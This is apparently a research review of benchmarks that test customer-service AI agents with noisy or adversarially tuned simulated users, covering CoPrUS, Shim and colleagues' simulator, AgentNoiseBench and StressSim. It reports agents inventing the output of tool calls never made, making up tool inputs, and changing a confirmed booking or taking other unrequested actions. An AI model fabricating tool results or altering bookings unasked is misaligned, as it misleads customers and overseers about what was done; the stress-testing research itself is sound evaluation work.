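| Error type | Share of added errors | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-understanding | 60% | The user notices at once and asks | "What do you mean by pending?" |
| Misunderstanding | 20% | The user notices only later | "Wait, I thought you'd already cancelled it?" |
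| Vaguely related question | 20% | The user asks about something in the same area | "Do you deliver lamps on Sundays?" |

Steindl and colleagues altered 18% of the dialogues, or nearly 1,900. They based this rate on an older study of spoken dialogue systems, which found communication errors in 19% of conversations, not counting speech recognition errors. They estimated the split between the three types because they had no data on how often each occurs in written chat.

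Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, first read up to five preceding turns and wrote the user's confused message. It then wrote the system's repair, and was given the user's next message from the original dialogue so that the repair would lead into it. For example, if the clerk originally asks how many nights the tourist wants and the tourist says "five", the new version adds a request for clarification and an explanation between the question and the answer. The dialogue then continues as before, so the existing labels for what the user wants remain valid. *ToolWeave (2026)*, a pipeline that creates dialogues about using software tools, also leaves noise until the dialogue is written, so noise is not always planned in a graph beforehand.

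A second language model, Prometheus 2, graded each new message from 1 to 5. The program kept the first candidate that scored 4 or more, or the best of ten if none did. Volunteers then graded 100 candidates, half of which Prometheus had accepted. In 18% of cases, Prometheus accepted a candidate that people would have rejected, and in 33% it rejected one that they would have accepted. Steindl and colleagues call this agreement imperfect but sufficient.

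Those percentages appear to be shares of all 100 candidates. If so, that is generous, because Prometheus and the volunteers agreed on whether to accept a message only 49% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The volunteers would have rejected 18 of the 50 messages that Prometheus accepted. Steindl and colleagues also report illogical turns in the finished dialogues, such as a user who misunderstands something that their earlier messages show they understood.

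Steindl and colleagues trained small dialogue models on the original and altered collections to see whether the additions did any harm. Most differences were tiny. For example, one model tracked the user's complete set of requirements correctly in 53.0% of turns with the altered data and 52.7% with the original. The largest change was a drop of about one point in how closely another model's replies matched the recorded ones. These results suggest that the new dialogues are safe to train on. The researchers say they did not measure whether models recover from misunderstandings, so CoPrUS can be used to test repair but does not yet show how well models do it.

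### Noise that can't respond

A fixed script has a clear advantage for studying noise because every model gets the same messages. A builder can also add a digression to one copy of a conversation without changing another word, so differences between the two scores can't come from variation in the customer's phrasing.

The same rigidity prevents mistakes from building up. In ALMITA, each test starts from the recorded history, whatever the model did in the previous test. Suppose a customer corrects an order number and the model cancels the wrong order. In the next test, the history shows that the right order was cancelled, and the model continues from there. With a real customer, the mistake might change the rest of the conversation, leading to an argument and an attempt to undo the cancellation.

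Scripted confusion has a related problem. In a CoPrUS dialogue, the user is puzzled by a sentence from the original human clerk. A model has to explain that sentence even if it would have worded it clearly, and it gets no credit for the misunderstanding it would have avoided.

*SAGE* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, keeps the procedure graph but replaces the script with a simulated user who answers according to a persona and the conversation so far. The noise can then depend on what the agent has just said, as it does when live simulators digress or lose patience. But two agents working on the same task no longer receive the same customer messages, so part of any difference in their scores may come from the simulator.

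## What happens when simulated users digress, lose patience or send unfinished messages?

Shim and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, built a live simulator whose noise depends partly on what the agent does. They started with a clear, cooperative simulated customer like those in τ-bench, played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They then used further calls to language models to change the customer's goal or rewrite the customer's messages. In the main experiment, each noisy conversation contained one of four behaviours.

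### How the simulator produces each behaviour

Some simulated customers ask for services that the agent can't provide. A language model reads the customer's goal and the list of the agent's tools, then adds three requests that no tool can fulfil. For example, a traveller might want a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. The correct booking stays the same, so the agent only has to decline or ignore the extra requests.

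To create a digression, the program picks a random description of an invented person from a large collection called Persona Hub. GPT-4o-mini then writes something this person might say: a factual question, a question about the agent's opinion, an opinion of their own, or a statement about their life. Another call merges the remark with the cooperative message, so a customer might use one message to ask for a train and for advice on what to see first. GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the agent's reply acknowledged the remark (an apology is enough). If it didn't, the customer complains in at least 15 words, either alongside the next useful message or instead of it.

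Impatient customers start out cooperative, but each failure or delay makes an outburst more likely. A failure is a reply in which the agent says it can't fulfil a request. A delay is any point at which the customer has provided all the necessary information and the agent hasn't finished. Outbursts have three levels of anger, and in them the customer may insult the agent, threaten it with legal action or bad publicity, or tell it to hurry up. After the first outburst, a rewriting step makes every later message terse and sarcastic without changing the facts.

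This definition of delay is harsh because a customer may lose their temper with an agent that is following the rules. Once the customer has given the order number and the reason for cancelling the lamp order, the agent has all the information it needs, but τ-bench's policy still requires it to ask for confirmation.

Unfinished messages are either very brief or sent too early. To produce a brief one, a model rewrites the cooperative message in the style of five fragments that real chatbot users typed, so a request to reserve a train for two people becomes "Book train, 2". To produce one sent too early, the program cuts the text at a random point, leaving something like "I want to res".

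### Keeping the task achievable

A random cut can remove an order number that the agent needs. Shim and colleagues therefore split each customer's goal into pieces of information, such as the day, the destination and the number of people. After every customer message, another language-model call, the tracker, marks which pieces the message contained. The tracker treats anything the program cut off as unsent, so the simulator has to send it again. If the simulator tries to end the conversation with pieces still unsent, the program adds the missing pieces to the message and the conversation continues.

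A separate check prevents customers from ending the chat too early. In one conversation, the customer wrote "Yes, please go ahead and proceed with the booking" and ended the chat in the same message, so the agent had no turn to make the booking. The check removes such an ending unless the customer is only saying thank you or is leaving in anger. The exception for anger may be a gap, because an impatient customer who has provided all the information might leave before the agent can use it.

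Finally, GPT-4o-mini checked whether the customer had conveyed the whole goal, and the team reran any conversation that failed until it passed. Only 37 of 1,230 conversations failed, and about half of those were false alarms, some because the checker hadn't matched "Wi-Fi" with "internet". The checker's verdicts on 40 conversations also agreed fairly well with a graduate student's (a correlation of 0.77). Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain much of the agents' drop in performance.

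### Success rates with each behaviour

Each agent attempted 89 MultiWOZ tasks, all with bookings for more than one service, and 157 τ-bench tasks. It attempted each task four times per condition, for a total of 356 MultiWOZ and 628 τ-bench conversations in each condition. An agent had 30 steps to finish, with each tool call or reply counting as one step. All five agents are models from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

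| Agent and benchmark | Clean | Unavailable service | Digression | Impatience | Unfinished message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, MultiWOZ | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MultiWOZ | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, MultiWOZ | 48.3% | 47.2% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MultiWOZ | 23.6% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 26.7% | 14.7% |
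| GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, τ-bench | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, τ-bench | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, τ-bench | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, τ-bench | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Digressions lowered scores the most, with an average relative drop of 29.1% over the ten rows, or 10.7 points in absolute terms. The average relative drop was 17.7% for unfinished messages, 12.3% for unavailable services and 10.6% for impatience. Excluding GPT-4.1-nano, which solved few tasks even with clean users, reduces the relative drop for digressions to 23.7%. Digressions produced the lowest score for all five agents on τ-bench but for only two of the five on MultiWOZ.

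Some of the differences are too small to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini's fall from 92.7% to 89.3% on MultiWOZ is 12 more failures in 356 conversations, which could be chance. Chance could also explain the two scores that rose under noise, GPT-4.1-nano's 3.1-point gain with impatient customers on MultiWOZ and Qwen3-30B's 2.2-point gain with unfinished messages on τ-bench. When the team repeated the GPT-4.1-nano test with a limit of 50 steps, impatience lowered the score by about three points.

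Performance losses of a similar size appear with a different simulator, even for strong agents. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026), which gives simulated users traits such as impatience, reports average losses of 4% to 20% on τ-bench for frontier models.

Combining two behaviours hurt GPT-4.1-mini much more than either did alone. When simulated users both digressed and sent unfinished messages, its success rate on MultiWOZ fell to 76.1%, a loss of 16.6 points and about twice the sum of the separate losses (3.4 and 4.5). Shim and colleagues consider this pair less natural than most, because people send fragments when typing and are more likely to digress face to face. They have similar doubts about impatient customers who digress, since digressing slows down the service. That pair produced the lowest τ-bench score, 33.8%. On both benchmarks, the most damaging pair was one that the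 researchers expect to be rare.

The results also depended on how the simulator produced the noise. For comparison, the team used a simpler simulator whose prompt just described the behaviours. When this simulator combined digressions with unfinished messages, GPT-4.1-mini fell only to 87.6% on MultiWOZ. Real customers might be closer to either simulator.

### How the agents failed

On MultiWOZ, the agent has to look up which tools exist and how to use them. When users asked for an unavailable service, several agents wasted steps repeating earlier lookups. GPT-4.1-mini made 0.02 repeated lookups per conversation with clean users and 0.57 with users who made such requests. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.29 and 1.91.

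Qwen3-235B rarely repeated a lookup, but it invented the output of tool calls it had never made. It did so 0.33 times per MultiWOZ conversation with clean users, 1.13 times when users asked for something unavailable and 1.01 times when they digressed. The other four agents almost never did this, so it looks like a weakness of one model rather than a general effect of noise.

When users sent unfinished messages, agents more often made up input fields for the tools. GPT-4.1-mini did this 1.05 times per MultiWOZ conversation, compared with 0.52 for clean users. On τ-bench, where the agent's instructions include the full documentation for every tool, this error almost disappeared. Unfinished messages also reduced performance less on τ-bench, by a relative average of 11% compared with 24% on MultiWOZ. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but supplying the documentation in advance may be an easy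 defence.

All five agents apologised more to impatient customers. On MultiWOZ, the share of replies containing an apology rose from 1% to 14% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 16% to 35% for Llama. Shim and colleagues argue that apologising too much delays the task and makes customers angrier. They point out that, among Llama and the two Qwen models, performance fell further for those that apologised more.

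The two OpenAI models don't fit this pattern. GPT-4.1-nano apologised the most, in 36% of its replies, but its MultiWOZ score didn't fall. GPT-4.1-mini apologised slightly more often than Qwen3-235B, but its score fell less. Failures may also cause the apologies rather than result from them, since an agent that keeps failing makes the customer angry and then has more to apologise for.

### Complaints, the step limit and other rules of the test

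An agent that ignores a digression gets a complaint, which may arrive in place of the information it was waiting for, and replying uses another of its 30 steps. Some of the drop in success may therefore come from these extra steps rather than from difficulty handling the digression itself. On MultiWOZ, digressions raised the share of conversations that failed by running out of steps by an average of 13 points, while success fell by 14. GPT-4.1-nano, which received the most complaints, ran out of steps in 15% of conversations with clean users and 44% with digressing ones. But for Qwen3-235B, this share rose only from 5% to 9% while success fell by more than 20 points, so its invented results are a more likely explanation for the drop.

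A confused agent might never finish, however many steps it had. The team tested this by rerunning the two weakest agents on MultiWOZ with a limit of 50 steps.

| Agent | Points lost to digressions, 30 steps | Points lost to digressions, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 21.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13.8 | 9.9 |

The gap between clean and noisy users persists, but it shrank by more than a third for one agent and more than a quarter for the other. Shim and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it remains at a comparable level. Each figure has a few points of chance error, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The reduction still suggests that the 30-step limit accounts for some of the headline loss, at least for weak agents.

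The team didn't test digressions without complaints on MultiWOZ or τ-bench, but it did on MINT, a benchmark in which the user comments on a model's attempts to answer questions or write programs. There, digressions lowered success by an average of about 6% over three agents and four sets of problems, compared with 32% for the same agents on MultiWOZ and τ-bench, where users also complained. The absence of complaints can't explain the whole difference, because a model in MINT has the problem from the start, whereas a booking agent depends on the customer for details.

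The team also removed the agent's option to hand the customer over to a person, along with the eight tasks in which handover was the right answer. In earlier runs on 60 τ-bench tasks, GPT-4.1-mini had handed over 17 of 240 clean conversations and 87 of 240 with impatient customers. With so many handovers, the results would have depended on whether a service offers handover at all. But many companies would want a furious customer to reach a human, and the published scores are for agents that can't arrange this.

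Nine annotators judged how realistic the noisy customers were by comparing conversations from the full simulator with conversations from the prompt-only one. They preferred the full simulator about 70% of the time, which is evidence that it is more realistic. The annotators had no conversations with real customers for comparison, so this result doesn't establish that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

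### Training agents on noisy users

Companies often train a small model on their own tasks because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Shim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and their simulator. In one version of the training data, all the customers were clean. In another, 40% were clean and each of the four noisy behaviours made up 15%.

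| Test condition | Trained on clean users only | Trained on clean and noisy users |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Unavailable service | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digression | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatience | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Unfinished message | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% |

Both versions used the same amount of training data, and the noisy conversations didn't harm performance with clean users. Most of the improvement came from one behaviour, asking for unavailable services, where success rose by 24.5 points. The other four conditions improved by about four points on average. Training only on clean users gives an agent no examples of customers asking for something impossible. When customers did so, the agent repeated lookups 1.86 times per conversation, compared with 0.07 for clean users. This may be a gap in the training examples that a modest number of refusals would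 fill.

The researchers also doubled the share of unfinished messages to 30% and reduced the other behaviours to 10% each. Success with unfinished messages rose to 82.3%, but small losses elsewhere left the average at 86.6%. They suggest equal shares as a reasonable default, with a larger share for any behaviour on which a company has to meet a minimum standard.

### Does the training carry over to other noise?

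In that experiment, the same simulator produced the noise in both the training data and the test. The agent may have learned to handle difficult customers in general, or only the habits of this simulator. Leaving one behaviour out of the training data and then testing on it would help distinguish these explanations, but Shim and colleagues didn't do this. Earlier work on simpler systems suggests that the benefit of training on noise can be narrow.

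Poddar, Wang and Reinspach (2022), in *DialAug*, trained models based on BERT to choose the right reply to a conversation from a list of candidates. During training, each model saw the original conversation and an altered copy, and learned that the same reply fitted both. The researchers then altered the test conversations, in the same way or in a different one. These are the shares of correct choices for conversations about cinema tickets:

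| Alteration in training | Test with early turns removed | Test with words reordered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Early turns removed | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| Words reordered | 75.9% | 89.1% |
| Words deleted | 76.4% | 86.0% |

Training on conversations with the early turns removed improved performance on missing turns but slightly worsened it on reordered words. Training on messages with deleted words also helped with reordered words, perhaps because both alterations disturb the wording within messages, but it made no difference to performance on missing turns.

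Poddar and colleagues had more success with ConMix, which replaces 30% of the words in a conversation with words from another one. On technical-support chats with deleted words, reordered words, typos or synonyms, it improved results by 1.3 to 3.5 points, although the training hadn't included these specific kinds of noise. It didn't help when the early turns were missing.

Training on artificial noise may also not prepare a model for noise written by people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, tested systems that pick out details such as a hotel's location or price range. Training a BERT-based system on random letter changes raised its score on typos from 67.6 to 78.0, but its scores on requests that people had paraphrased, padded or shortened each fell by less than one point. Even training on sentences with randomly deleted words barely helped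 with shortened requests (87.7 to 88.0), presumably because people don't leave out words at random.

These systems were far less capable than current agents, so they are only a rough guide. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested transfer with a newer type of model. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. Some of these users were role-playing models, with or without instructions such as "Be Impatient". Another was a model trained on real users' messages from WildChat. They then tested every assistant with a new simulator trained on later WildChat conversations.

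Language-model judges gave the untrained assistant 61.1 out of 100 in this test. It scored 73.0 after training with the plain role-player, 76.8 after training with role-players that had personality instructions, and 82.8 after training with the simulator based on real messages. Adding personality instructions therefore helped somewhat, but basing the simulator on real messages helped more.

In writing tasks, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with the plain role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is not detectably better than chance. For the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages, the figure was 58.1%. The team didn't test the version with personality instructions on people. Booking agents might benefit less, because writing has no single correct outcome and the choice of simulator made no clear difference to maths and programming on a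 separate benchmark.

Agents can also become too used to one simulator's phrasing. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that agents trained with a highly predictable simulated user got worse when another model played the user, while agents trained with a more random version of the same simulator did not. Making the simulator realistic may help more than randomness alone. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 difficult behaviours, such as gradually changing the requirements. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user on all nine simulated users that were new to both groups.

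*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tested whether training with simulated customers designed to behave like real people helps an agent deal with another team's noisy simulator and with people. An automated search repeatedly revised the simulated customers' instructions to make their behaviour more like that of real people on τ-bench tasks. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 4 31B on successful conversations, either with ordinary simulated customers alone or with a mixture that included the new ones. They then tested both agents with sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused customers from the simulator in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*. The agent trained on the mixture did 17% better in relative terms on shop tasks, and 8% better on shop and airline tasks together.

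Both agents then talked to 36 people in 239 live chats. The agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% of its chats, and the other agent in 29.5%. If each agent had about half of the chats, the margin of error on that 6.9-point difference is roughly plus or minus 12 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers found that the odds of success about doubled after they adjusted for differences between tasks. Unwanted actions, such as a change the customer hadn't asked for, fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the training helped.

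## How can noise be made demanding without making the task unfair?

A noisy test is fair only if a competent agent could still pass it. Suppose the noise removes the order number from the customer's request to cancel the lamp, and the customer can't supply it when asked. No agent could be sure of cancelling the right order. Or suppose the noise changes the lamp's order number, 1001, to the kettle's, 1002. An agent that cancels the kettle has done what the customer asked, but the answer key counts it as a failure. Shim and colleagues' tracker guards against missing details, but it would not be enough to catch a changed number, because the altered request is complete and the agent can carry it out.

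### Checking that the task is still the same

*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for altering a test. The new version must be well-formed, the change must be of a permitted kind, the facts that define the task must stay the same, and an agent must still be able to complete the task. The paper studies attacks on agents, but the conditions also apply to messy customers.

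Some builders instead accept any change that keeps the text similar to the original, as measured by an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers. When Shahriyar and colleagues tried this on office tasks such as payments, the similarity limits accepted 75% to 100% of the edits that changed the task, for example by naming a different payee. The limits also rejected 24% to 45% of the added notes that left the task intact. Adding a note changes a text more than replacing one name does, so a similarity limit might accept the wrong order number and reject the harmless remark about Lisbon.

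Running a saved solution is a better check, but it is incomplete. *ContractBench* (2026), a test of agents that call online services, includes a task only if a scripted solution passes it. A passing script proves that the task is solvable but not that noise has left it unchanged, and a failing script doesn't prove that the task is impossible. In 96 test cases, Shahriyar and colleagues found 32 in which the saved solution failed although another permitted route worked, and 16 in which it succeeded although the task had changed.

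### Five kinds of user noise

AgentNoiseBench, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds noise to existing benchmarks. To choose the kinds of noise, the team labelled and counted problems in a large collection of logs of people using agents. They kept the problems that were common and hard to deal with, but don't report how common each one was.

Their examples start from an airline customer who asks exactly how many suitcases they can bring on their reservation.

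| Kind of noise | What changes in the example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | The customer no longer mentions the reservation |
| Inconsistent instruction | The customer thinks the answer is one or three, but isn't sure |
| Redundant information | The customer asks the same question twice |
| Topic drift | The customer also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| Boundary probing | The customer also asks about taking one suitcase too many |

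None of these changes the baggage allowance, so the answer to the original question stays the same. They are also fairly mild. The "inconsistent" customer expresses doubt without contradicting anything, unlike the customer who wants the lamp order both cancelled and sent to a new address.

### Tuning the noise against a strong agent

A language model, the noise generator, rewrites the user's messages and the tools' results. Wang and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and search for the instructions that make its noise most harmful:

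θ* = arg max over θ of L_deg(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to I_solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

- x is a user message or tool result that the agent is about to receive.
- θ is the generator's system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it how to write noise.
- G(x; θ) is the noisy version of x that the generator writes under those instructions.
- A_ref is the reference agent. Wang and colleagues give OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, as their example.
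- L_deg measures how much the noise lowers the reference agent's performance.
- I_solvable is 1 if the task can still be solved and 0 if it can't.
- θ* is the prompt that does the most damage while keeping I_solvable at 1.

After the search, the team freezes θ* and uses it for every agent, so the instructions are always the same. The messages still vary because each conversation develops differently. The team expects noise that disrupts a strong agent to disrupt others too.

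The formula makes solvability an absolute requirement, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how to calculate I_solvable. Other papers describe their checks. *TRACE* (2026), a system for generating exercises in finding causes in operational data, first generates varied exercises freely. A verifier that is given the true cause then keeps only those in which the signs of that cause are detectable in what the agent will see, stronger than any misleading signal and distinguishable from other causes. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) puts its noise through automated checks, review by a model and a human audit. Without similar checks, readers of AgentNoiseBench can't tell how many failures were due to the agent and how many to noise that made the task unsolvable.

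### Lucky successes and repeated runs

An agent that guesses which order to cancel can reach the correct final state by luck. Wang and colleagues' gated rule, which also requires every step to be valid, would still fail it:

gated success = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T × c

T is the number of steps, each v is 1 if that step was valid and 0 if it wasn't, and c is 1 if the final outcome is correct. A single invalid step makes the product 0.

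The rule gives no credit to an agent that makes a mistake and then repairs it, even if the customer gets what they wanted. It is also sensitive to errors in judging the steps. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of valid steps, a faultless conversation of 30 steps would pass only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). If noise made conversations longer, these errors would lower the noisy score more than the clean one. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they judge each step. They describe their main measure as the average task success rate over four attempts, so the published scores may not use the rule.

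The four attempts reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2's nine-point fall under user noise on τ²-bench is about 3.6 times the chance error expected from the reported spread between runs. o3's fall from 0.70 to 0.68 is only 1.4 times the chance error and could easily be luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per agent to detect a difference of two percentage points reliably, and 36 to detect one point. More runs wouldn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. To save money, Wang and colleagues used only a quarter of the tasks in each scenario, which left about a dozen for the airline.

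### What the 20.8% drop includes

Across 24 models, nearly all from 2025, noise lowered success by an average of 20.8%. This is a relative drop, and it covers faulty tool results as well as messy users. Wang and colleagues added both kinds of noise to τ²-bench and to VitaBench, which has delivery and in-store tasks. They also tested search questions, which involve no conversation with a user, so all the noise there came from tools. Averaging the relative drops in the published scores separates the two sources:

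| Benchmark | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 11% | 35% |
| VitaBench | 19% | 24% |

(These averages don't exactly match the paper's combined figures of 21.2% and 24.1%.) Messy users therefore hurt the agents' performance much less than the headline suggests, especially on τ²-bench.

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can often work out what a badly worded request means, whereas a faulty tool takes away its only evidence about the world. This explanation is plausible, but it raises a question of fairness. In their example of an erroneous result, the booking tool reports a first-class ticket with three bags, when the true record shows economy class and one bag. An agent with no other source hasn't reasoned badly if it tells the customer that the booking includes three bags.

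*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using a false result only if the agent could find contradicting evidence before relying on it. In 44 of 1,191 conversations with such faults, the agent relied on the false information and saw the contradicting evidence at some point, but it had seen that evidence before first using the affected fact in only 17. AgentNoiseBench's scores don't separate errors made after seeing contradicting evidence from errors made without it, so some of the 35% may reflect missing evidence rather than poor judgement.

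### Which noise does the most damage?

Wang and colleagues report that, of the kinds of user noise, contradictory instructions lowered performance most and ambiguous ones did limited harm. They suggest that models can guess the likely meaning of a vague request but can't reconcile incompatible ones. Their detailed scores don't support that ranking. The table gives average percentage scores over the 17 entries for each type of task (one model appears twice, with and without its reasoning mode).

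| Task | Clean | Ambiguity | Contradiction | Topic drift | Redundancy | Boundary probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 72.3 | 54.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| In-store | 54.7 | 38.9 | 37.1 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 50.4 |
| Delivery | 38.0 | 35.1 | 39.5 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 |

Ambiguity lowered scores more than contradiction did on shop tasks and slightly less on in-store tasks. On delivery tasks, four of the five kinds of noise appear to have improved scores. This apparent improvement may come from the clean scores, which differ between tables. GPT-4.1's clean delivery score is 38.0% in the user-noise table and 48.6% in the tool-noise table.

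The airline scores look even less reliable. All 16 scores for boundary probing are identical to the clean scores, and all 16 for ambiguity are within 0.1 points of those for misleading tool results. Separate runs would almost never produce such matches, so someone probably made a mistake in compiling the tables. Until Wang and colleagues correct them, the ranking of noise types is weak evidence about what confuses agents.

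Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of a task hurt most models more than noise at the beginning or end. They attribute this to agents reasoning cautiously at first, committing to decisions in the middle, and having few choices left at the end. They also measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write next, in 50 sampled runs. User noise raised it at the first step, and tool noise raised it from the middle onwards. They acknowledge that these are only correlations. A simpler explanation for the timing result is that agents often make the decisive change to the database midway, so late noise can do less harm. Timing the noise relative to that change, rather than to the length of the conversation, would help distinguish the two explanations.

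They also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models often do worse because they treat noise as meaningful and build an argument around it. The first claim fits the main results better than the second. On τ²-bench, user noise reduced performance by an average of 10% for reasoning models and 13% for other models. Seven models were tested with reasoning both on and off. Turning it on increased the relative drop for four and reduced it for three, mostly by small amounts. Reasoning models may well rationalise noise in some conversations, but reasoning doesn't consistently make models more fragile.

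### Searching for the hardest fair customer

If the team tuned the noise against o3, that model should have been among the worst affected, but it had the smallest relative drop from user noise on τ²-bench. The detailed shop scores do not match that result, since o3 fell from 80.0% to an average of 69.6% over the five kinds of noise. Either way, the AgentNoiseBench results are not good evidence that the tuning worked as intended.

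Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) tested the approach more directly in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*. Their system, StressSim, searches for the most difficult customer for each task and each agent. A language model proposes tactics for the customer, the system tries them on the agent, and the model revises the most damaging ones. The search uses up to 20 trial conversations per task.

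The validity rules are explicit. The customer must state or confirm every required detail before the agent supplies it. The customer must also sound natural, stay consistent, allow progress, avoid excessive repetition and genuinely pursue the goal. Language-model judges check all this. The search scores each conversation as follows:

score = −(share of subtasks completed) − 5 × (1 if invalid, 0 if valid)

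A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, while an invalid one can't score above −5. The search therefore always ranks a valid customer above an invalid one, however much damage the invalid one does. The researchers also removed invalid conversations from the final results and ran them again.

Each figure in the table is the success rate on a single attempt, averaged over 50 τ-bench shop tasks. Neither agent is now its developer's newest model.

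| Simulated customer | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Tuned against GPT-5.4 nano | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| Tuned against Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.4% | 52.4% |
| Tuned against GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 33.2% |

Customers tuned against the agent under test caused relative drops of 35% for Gemini and 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But customers tuned against the other two models did not measurably harm GPT-5.6 Sol. This counts against the assumption that noise tuned on one agent will be hard for others. However, Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether customers tuned against their largest model are also hard for smaller ones, which is closer to the assumption AgentNoiseBench relies on.

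Hand-written noise may also become easier to handle as models improve. When Sharma and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on MultiWOZ with Shim and colleagues' digressing customers, it succeeded 94.0% of the time, the same rate as with standard customers. Requests for unavailable services still lowered its success rate to 65.2%. StressSim rarely used fragments or other surface noise. Its most widespread tactic was to hold back a detail until later in the conversation.

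One of its conversations shows how difficult it can be to tell a hard task from an unfair one. The customer had just booked a restaurant for Sunday at noon. They then asked what time was available after 16:45 on Monday, meaning a train but not mentioning one. The agent, GPT-5.4 nano, moved the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. A person might have misunderstood the question too, but a careful one would have asked before changing a confirmed booking, so it seems fair to count this as a failure.

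Two people checked the judges' verdicts on 100 conversations and mostly agreed with them. The judges were least reliable when deciding whether the customer had supplied all the details, because they tended to reject conversations that people found acceptable. These rejections make the test less efficient but shouldn't make it unfair.

These checks also need to be tested. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Four published methods for evaluating simulators each detected at most six of the ten. None detected when a simulated user favoured one agent over the others, although this changed the agents' ranking.

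### Hard cases and ordinary customers

AgentNoiseBench's tuning favours wordings that cause failure over those that customers use most, so a contradictory request in the benchmark may be harder than the average one in the logs. The drop in performance therefore reflects a hard case rather than an average one, although StressSim's larger drops suggest that it isn't the worst case.

The tuning may have added less difficulty than the design implies. On Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public ranking of agents, eight of the leading entries kept between 84% and 98% of their accuracy when the prompts were reworded. Their average loss was about 8%, not far below the 11% loss from user noise on τ²-bench. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differ, and because these eight agents were among the most robust in the ranking.

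Weighting the noisy scores to match ordinary customers would require counting how often each kind of noise occurs. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, made such a count for tools. They logged 177,700 tool results on nine benchmarks, found errors in 24,510 (14%), and based the faults in their training tasks on those errors.

Hard tests are useful even without such weights. They can reveal faults that a developer can fix before release, such as changing a confirmed booking without asking. Even one such failure is worth knowing about, however rare the message that caused it, because the customer may lose the table. Hard tests also make it easier to tell good agents apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94% on MultiWOZ with standard customers, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. With StressSim's customers, it succeeded on 86% of single attempts, and its chance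 of completing the same task in all four attempts fell from 92% to 62%.

Adaptive noise is better for finding an agent's weaknesses because the search targets that agent. But when each agent faces its own worst customer, the agents take different tests, and a more successful search could make the better agent look worse. A fixed noise prompt, such as AgentNoiseBench's, allows a more even comparison, including between teams. Dong and colleagues, for example, used it to compare their training method with others, and reported that a small model they had trained on noisy tasks scored highest, at 29.1.

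## How well do models handle slips, self-corrections and interruptions?

Much of the messiness in conversation is milder than the behaviour StressSim searches for. People say "um", restart sentences and correct themselves while their request stays clear. "Please cancel order 1002, sorry, 1001, the lamp" contains all four parts of a self-correction. The customer gives the wrong number ("1002"), breaks off, adds a filler ("sorry") and gives the correction ("1001"). To recover the request, a listener has to replace the wrong number and the filler with the correction.

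Speakers can leave out the filler, and nothing marks where the withdrawn words begin. If the customer had said "cancel order 1002, sorry, change the address on it", the listener would have to drop "cancel" but keep the order number.

Annotators marked 5.9% of words as disfluent in Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations, according to a count cited in *DRIVE* (Chavda, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025). The callers were talking to other people, so the rate may differ for someone talking to a machine.

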